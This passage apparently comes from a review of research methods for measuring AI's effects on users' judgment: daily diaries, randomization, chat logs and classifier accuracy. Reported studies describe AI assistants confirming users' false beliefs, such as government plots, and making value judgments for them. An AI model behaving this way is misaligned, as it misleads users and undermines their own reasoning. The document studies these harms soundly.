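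People with higher combined scores for working memory and stopping reported drinking alcohol on fewer days in the past three months, but the correlation was −0.23, so the score explained only about 5% of the variance. The best single working-memory score had a nearly equal correlation of −0.21, and the risk-taking scores showed no similar link. Since people reported their drinking from memory, the study does not show that a low score on a given evening predicts drinking that night.

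These results suggest that brief unassisted tests of AI users are practical if researchers combine several sessions. If one session of the stopping task has a reliability of 0.51, the average of four sessions should have a reliability of about 0.81. Of the four tasks, the information-gathering task comes closest to measuring judgment, and it was also the most reliable. Researchers could add a task in which people see a short AI answer, sometimes with a planted error, and decide whether to accept it.

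As with other tests taken at home, people could consult a chatbot. A short time limit would help, and the app could record when someone leaves the test. Researchers would also need a large supply of new questions.

### What have daily studies of AI users found?

Most studies of AI that use this approach ask people once a day, as Zhao and colleagues did in their trial of giving up AI. In *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* (Li, Yang and Bao, 2026), 260 Chinese design students reported their AI use and confidence in their design work on each of 14 class days. They completed 3,558 of 3,640 possible reports (98%).

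When a student used AI one standard deviation more than usual, her confidence on the next day of classes was 0.04 standard deviations higher (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08). Higher confidence also predicted more AI use the next day, by 0.06. Both links are tiny, and an unusually productive week could contribute to both. The link from AI use to confidence was stronger among students who had reported more everyday hassles at the start. The study measured what students believed they could do, so the rise in confidence could reflect better skills or overconfidence.

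For *The dark side of employee-generative AI collaboration in the workplace*, Hai, Long and colleagues (2025) collected 1,050 daily observations from 229 service workers. Working with generative AI was associated with feeling more disconnected from the job, which was in turn associated with cutting corners. The link was stronger among people whose jobs demanded more digital skills and tools. Hai and colleagues write that AI use increases this disconnection, but AI use was not randomly assigned, and a tedious day could cause both the AI use and the disconnection. The study also averaged fewer than five days per person, too few to learn much about any one worker.

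*Using Augmentation-Based AI Tool at Work* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that frequent AI use during a workday was associated with more learning and, in turn, better performance. It was also associated with information overload, which predicted worse performance and poorer recovery from work. Measuring only one of these paths would have missed either the benefit or the harm.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have prompted people several times a day to track whether they try a task before asking AI, check its answers and stop using it when they meant to. Some studies send several prompts a day for other purposes. *Living the Novel* (2025) asked 12 people two or three times a day about their use of an app for talking with characters from novels, mainly to learn how easily they could resume after interruptions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development is using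 phone prompts to study flow, or deep absorption in a task, while people use generative AI.

Studies of AI use could follow the model of a smartphone study in which vanden Abeele, Hendrickson and colleagues tracked 221 students' phone use and had them report procrastination five times a day for 30 days. With 150 reports from each person, the reliability of a person's reaction to AI in the invented example would rise to 0.60.

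### Missed prompts and hurried answers

People are most likely to miss prompts when they are busy or upset, which may be when they rely on AI most. Suppose the manager is busy half the time. She hands over hard tasks without trying them 60% of the time when busy and 20% when calm, so her true rate is 40%. If she answers half the prompts when busy and 90% when calm, the rate in her reports will be 34%. If an assistant made her days busier, she would miss more prompts, and the measured effect would be smaller than the real one.

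Zech and colleagues acknowledge that missing data may not be random, but suggest that systematic gaps would only make their analyses more conservative. But in a study of AI, such gaps could make harm look either smaller or larger. The problem could be most serious for vulnerable users. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* calls for frequent survey prompts to track chatbot use and suicide risk in young people, who may be least likely to reply on their worst days. Researchers could send a short catch-up question in the evening, though the answers would rely more on memory.

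Prompts can also change what they measure. *How to set up a psychedelic study* (2025) describes DMT research in which people who did not have to rate their experience during it later reported a stronger experience and a larger fall in depressive symptoms. Asking the manager six times a day whether she checked an AI's answer might well teach her to check. Diefenbach and colleagues had 32 students keep a ten-day diary of what they gained and lost through AI. People who are looking for losses will probably notice more of them. Researchers can estimate such effects by randomly giving some participants far fewer prompts and comparing the groups on a final test.

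People may also answer carelessly, and a badly designed questionnaire encourages this. In Hofmann and colleagues' study, people who reported a desire had about two more minutes of questions, while those who reported none were finished at once, so anyone in a hurry had a reason to say no. A questionnaire can avoid this by asking people who answer "I faced no hard task" just as many questions on another subject, so that lying saves no time.

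Even careful, honest people may not know how they think. The manager may believe that she checked a draft when she only skimmed it, or that she would have reached the assistant's conclusion anyway. It is better to ask whether she opened another source and what she changed. Researchers should also compare her answers with her results on the planted-error task. If people who report more checking catch no more errors, their reports may mostly reflect how they like to see themselves.

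### Randomizing within one person's day

Deadlines can affect both AI use and thinking, and asking people questions more often does not separate these effects from those of AI. Researchers can do so by randomizing when the same person uses AI. Each workday, the manager's phone could randomly select the morning or the afternoon to be AI-free, and she would take a brief test without AI at the end of each half. Over 20 workdays, she would have 20 half-days with AI and 20 without. Chance would determine whether deadlines and the effects of bad nights fell in the half-days with AI or those without it.

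A lighter version randomizes individual prompts. When the manager reports that she is about to start a hard task, her phone randomly shows either a suggestion to try for ten minutes before asking an AI or nothing. Health researchers call this a micro-randomized trial. Researchers can measure the suggestion's effect by comparing what happens in the next hour with and without it, as long as they include the times she ignores it.

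Under the assumptions in the earlier example, a study of 200 people with 40 half-days each would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 1.5 points. For the manager alone, the difference would have to exceed about 12 points to be distinguishable from chance. Randomization removes bias from the estimate of her reaction, but the estimate is still imprecise because it is based on only 40 noisy scores.

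She might also save her hardest emails for the half of the day when she can use AI, as participants in Oh and colleagues' diary study put off tasks until they had ChatGPT back. Comparing the quality of her own emails across the two halves would then be misleading, so researchers should give her tasks of similar difficulty in both and count what she postpones. The effects of one half-day may also carry over into the next. If she is still annoyed in the afternoon about having had no assistant that morning, the difference between the two halves will look smaller than it is.

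Carryover is a much greater problem for slow effects. If a year of AI use has weakened the manager's judgment, it will be just as weak in the mornings as in the afternoons, and the comparison will show no harm. Researchers could switch her AI access on and off by the month instead, but a year would give them only six months with it and six without to compare.

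## What can records of conversations and device use show?

Behavioral logs, the records that software automatically keeps of what people do, need almost no cooperation from users. They can cover years of ordinary use and include people who would never join a study. Studies that prompt people several times a day need a lot of cooperation, and the prompts can change how people behave.

| Kind of log | What it offers | What it usually lacks |
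|---|---|---|
| Company chat records | Millions of real conversations | Other companies' products and facts about users' lives |
| Donated chat histories | One person's conversations over months or years, which researchers can pair with surveys or tests | People who are unwilling to share |
| Browser and phone records | Time spent on many apps and websites | What people asked the AI and why |
| Work and learning platforms | The work itself, including answers, errors and speed | AI use outside the platform |

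Donated histories are the easiest of these for outside researchers to get. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the 300 participants used their right of access under European data protection law to obtain their conversations and donate them.

Thirty-six students donated full account exports for *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025). Each export contained the text and time of every conversation.

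### How well do people know their own use?

Most studies of AI use ask people how much they use it. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, tested how accurate such answers are for digital media, mostly phones and social media. Across 44 studies, self-reported use correlated with logged use at only 0.38 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.42). In 49 comparisons of average self-reported use with average logged use, the self-reports were too high in 23, too low in 23, and within 5% in only three.

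A correlation of 0.38 between self-reported and logged use makes harm much harder to detect with self-reports. Suppose logged AI use has a true correlation of 0.20 with poor judgment. If the errors in people's self-reports are unrelated to their judgment, researchers who rely on self-reports should expect a correlation of about 0.08. They would need about 1,360 people to detect it, compared with 194 if they used logs. If people with poor judgment also misjudge their own use, the correlation based on self-reports could be too high or too low.

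Questionnaires about problematic use correlated with logged use even more weakly, at 0.25. The low correlation does not by itself discredit the questionnaires, because hours of use do not show loss of control without evidence of what people intended. For this reason, *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), a study of TikTok, used surveys alongside logs.

There is less evidence on chatbots. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analyzed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people. They looked for requests that treat the AI as an authority on a personal question, such as whether to leave a job. Participants made more of these requests than they had reported, and many were unhappy when they saw the results. Some of the gap may reflect different definitions, since a user might think she was asking for ideas when the researchers' model classified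 her prompt as a request for a decision. A study of 52 volunteers also cannot show how large the gap is among users in general.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer AI service. They looked for conversations that could distort people's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgments, or take over actions that should reflect their values.

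AI models screened and rated the conversations, and no person read them. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely, including how vulnerable the user was and how much they depended on the AI.

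The most common severe form was potential distortion of reality, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). For example, an AI might confirm a user's belief that the government is plotting against her. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

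These are rates of potential harm, because the researchers used a model to infer from each conversation how it might affect the user. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message the AI wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. The true rates could be higher, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. They could also be lower if the model misclassified some conversations.

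Some of the model's inferences were clearly doubtful. One group of conversations that it rated as severe cases of treating the AI as a master included code comments such as "Problem solved, my master". Even an accurate rating would not show that a user's judgment had declined. Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from loss of skill, so a manager who could no longer write an email but was happy with the assistant's version would not count as disempowered.

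To validate the ratings, a person labeled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus 4.5 matched the person's rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is easy on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe." The researchers chose the 50 conversations to include many severe cases, so the test does not measure how often the model raises false alarms in ordinary use, where severe cases are rare.

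### Why rare harms produce so many false alarms

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 shows real harm, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of harmless ones (its specificity). In a million conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, or about 8%, would show real harm.

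| Specificity | Share of all conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.19% | 47% |
| 99.99% | 0.10% | 90% |

With a specificity of 99%, the share flagged is about 11 times the true rate. Researchers can correct for this if they know the classifier's error rates:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

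But a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can badly distort the corrected estimate. If researchers believe the rate is 0.95% when it is really 1%, they will estimate that 0.16% of conversations are harmful instead of 0.10%.

Sharma and colleagues' classifier flagged only 0.076% of all conversations for severe distortion of reality, so its false-alarm rate for that category must be much lower than 1%. But even a rate of 0.05% would make about two thirds of those flags wrong. Fifty conversations are far too few to detect such a rate, because a classifier that made no false alarms on 50 harmless conversations could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 6%.

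The most efficient way to check the classifier is to have people read a random sample of the conversations it flagged and count how many it flagged correctly. They would also need to read some that it did not flag, to estimate how many it missed. Both checks require users' permission or a secure way to review private conversations.

### Did the problem grow?

Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

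A trend in a measured rate can be more trustworthy than its level, because a constant false-alarm rate does not create a rise. But the mix of people who leave feedback may have changed. For example, as models improved, fewer people may have complained about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the feedback. Sharma and colleagues found that a shift toward riskier topics did not fully explain the rise, but they could not identify its cause. New Claude models came out around the same time, and users may also have become more willing to confide in the AI.

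Users more often gave a thumbs up to conversations with potential distortion than to others. They also gave unusually good ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but poor ratings to those in which they seemed to regret their actions. User satisfaction is therefore an unreliable measure of whether a conversation did harm.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied more than 3 million conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. A model answered up to 25 questions about each conversation, such as whether the user seemed lonely or whether the AI used a pet name. It started with five broad questions and went on to the detailed questions related to each one only if the answer was yes.

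The researchers compared randomly chosen voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. Every emotional sign was more common in power users' conversations. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, most showed any given sign rarely or never, but a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users could easily hide harm to such a small group.

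Phang and colleagues also followed power users for up to three months. For most, emotional signs stayed about level or became less common, but for a few they became more common. People entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so some of the later decline may have been regression to the mean. The researchers could not tell whether the increases came from the AI or from events in users' lives.

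There is little evidence that the classifiers worked. Phang and colleagues checked each one against a small set of examples but did not report error rates. They also compared the results with survey answers from about 400 users. Those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more emotional signs, which suggests that the classifiers detected something real but does not show that they could identify a lonely or dependent person. Mitchell and colleagues warn that models that infer psychological traits from text may approximate those traits only weakly, and only in a particular context.

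The study also illustrates why a correlation in logs may not be causal. In its preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. But Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text in their 28-day trial and found no clear sign that voice made users more emotional. The difference in the logs may arise because people who want an emotional conversation choose to speak.

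### Mathematics problems that students could hand to AI

Records of work can show changes that people would not admit to in a survey. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, cite research on 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those who clearly used AI for their coursework denied it. For their own study, they analyzed 3.2 million records of students learning topics on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, between 2015 and 2025.

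They compared word problems, which students could paste into a chatbot, with problems that required students to read and manipulate a graph on the screen. Their model was:

average log time = topic's usual level + quarter's usual level + *b* × quarters since ChatGPT (word problems only) + error

For college students, *b* was −0.0284. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, this adds up to about a 27% fall in the time they spent on word problems relative to graph problems. The researchers applied the same method to 12.2 million responses from a college placement test, which some students took under supervision and others took alone.

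| Setting | Change in relative time on word problems | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8% to 6.7% |
| Learning, middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| Learning, high school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| Learning, college | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |
| Placement test, unsupervised | −11.6% | −16.3% to −6.5% |
| Placement test, supervised | 0.0% | −3.0% to 3.1% |

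The researchers never observed anyone using AI, but this pattern is hard to explain without it. Students spent about the same time on graph problems as before. In high school and college, word problems had been getting slightly slower relative to graph problems before ChatGPT, so the fall in time spent on word problems did not continue an earlier trend. If students had simply become quicker at word problems, they should also have been quicker under supervision.

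Less time does not necessarily mean less learning, so Rismanchian and colleagues also checked whether students answered supervised questions correctly. Most students take the placement test once unsupervised, practice on the platform, and then take it again. The researchers used only the one question in 30 that the platform chose independently of a student's earlier answers, to avoid bias from how it selects questions.

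On these supervised questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the 11 quarters. If students had originally answered 60% correctly, this drop would take them to about 53%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students used AI.

The evidence that AI reduced learning is weaker than the evidence that students used it. The supervised result comes from only 6,698 answers, and its interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The learning records and the placement tests came from different groups of students, so the researchers could not check whether the students who rushed through word problems were the ones who later got them wrong.

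Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no other explanation they can identify predicts the whole pattern, including the opposite results with and without supervision. But the pattern could have two causes. AI could explain the rise on unsupervised tests, while something else, such as weaker reading among students whose schooling the pandemic disrupted, could have lowered supervised scores on word problems. Response times under supervision stayed steady, which is some evidence against this, since weak readers would probably take longer.

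Randomized trials make the AI explanation more plausible, though they do not all agree. Bastani and colleagues' trial also found a loss in mathematics. Contractor and Reyes's trial found gains, but among students who spent as long on the task with AI as without it, unlike those on ALEKS. AI probably reduced what some students learned, but the 25% figure is too uncertain to use as an estimate of how much. Four of the five researchers on the ALEKS study work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

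The comparison will also become harder to repeat. AI agents can now read graphs and operate a browser, so students can use them for graph problems too. If they do, the gap between the two kinds of problem could shrink even as students rely on AI more.

### A benchmark of AI behavior

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) turned expert advice and 26 existing benchmarks into 809 tests of how an AI treats its users. Some tests check for good behavior, such as encouraging people to reason for themselves, and others for bad behavior, such as making value judgments for them.

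The benchmark uses simulated users, so despite its name, it does not measure AI's impact on humans. One model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the AI under test, and another model judges the result. In one example, a simulated learner presses the AI to choose between a design course and a programming course. The AI passes if it still invites the learner to weigh the options.

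Across 48,540 conversations, the ten models showed the desired behavior in 68.7% of the tests for good behavior and avoided the harmful behavior in 53.1% of the tests for harmful behavior. The simulated users deliberately tried to make the models fail, so these figures do not measure how often the models behave badly in ordinary use. When experts reviewed a sample, their majority verdict matched the judge's 83.3% of the time. This agreement supports the scores as a measure of AI behavior, but the scores cannot show whether people who get a direct recommendation become worse at making decisions.

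ImpactBench could help researchers choose which models to compare in a trial. If people randomly assigned to a high-scoring model later did better on unassisted tests than those assigned to a low-scoring one, that would be some evidence that the scores predict harm.

### What is missing from a log?

A company's records might show that the manager asked for a draft refusal and thanked the assistant, but not whether she had already written a draft herself, rewrote the assistant's version, or sent it. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not have linked her request to a complaint the following week about the result.

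A person may use several AI products. If she moves from ChatGPT to Claude in March, OpenAI's records will show her use falling and Anthropic's will show a new user, even though her habits have not changed. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) asked people which other chatbots they used but collected histories only from ChatGPT. Browser and phone records can show switching, but they may miss an assistant built into an email program.

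Models change during a study. If a manager's requests to an assistant become shorter partway through, she may be thinking less, or a new model may need less explanation. Researchers need to know which model wrote each reply. They could then compare people who got a new model at different times, or keep a sample of users on the same model throughout.

Donated chats introduce another bias because people choose whether to share them. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, people who disclosed more to their companions were more likely to donate their chats, and those with higher well-being were less likely to do so. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured. But in the study of AI-assisted submissions, 425 donors and 342 non-donors had almost the same number of ChatGPT conversations per day, though all were established users who had joined the research.

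Removing names does not make a chat history anonymous, because people type in details of their health, work and relationships. The manager's history would also contain complaints from clients who never agreed to take part. Having models rather than people read the conversations gives users some protection, but it makes mistakes harder to find. Sharma and colleagues noticed that their automated summaries did not always match the underlying conversations.

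Companies control the largest collections of conversations and decide who can study them. Anthropic employees led the Claude study, and OpenAI employees led the ChatGPT study. Both teams reported findings that could embarrass their employers and published the instructions they gave their classifiers. But outsiders can't rerun the analyses on the same conversations or know what other analyses the companies have done but not released.

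### Linking logs to unassisted tests

Researchers could learn much more by collecting logs and unassisted test scores from the same people. For example, ALEKS has records of both practice and supervised tests. If researchers could link each student's records, they could see whether the students who sped up most on word problems in practice later did worst on word problems on the supervised tests.

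Researchers could use a year of the manager's chat history to find which tasks she had stopped doing herself. Suppose she now gives the assistant nearly all her difficult emails but still prepares her own budgets. The researchers could test her on both at the start and end of the year. If her email score fell by eight points and her budget score by one, a generally bad year would be a less likely explanation than if both had fallen equally. The comparison would be much more informative across several hundred managers.

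A user might have started delegating emails to an AI assistant because she was already getting worse at writing them, so the strongest design would combine logs with random assignment of which tasks people hand over. Researchers could then use the logs to check whether participants followed their instructions, instead of relying on participants' memories.

Such a study needs access that few outside researchers have. Participants would have to agree to share their histories from every assistant they use, and companies would have to provide them in a compatible form, with times and model versions. If some people won't share the text, a company could run the researchers' classifier on its own servers and release only the labels, matched to test scores through a code. An independent team would still need to read some conversations, with permission, to measure the classifier's errors. Employers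 should not see individual results, or the managers who most fear they are losing their skills will have good reason not to take part.
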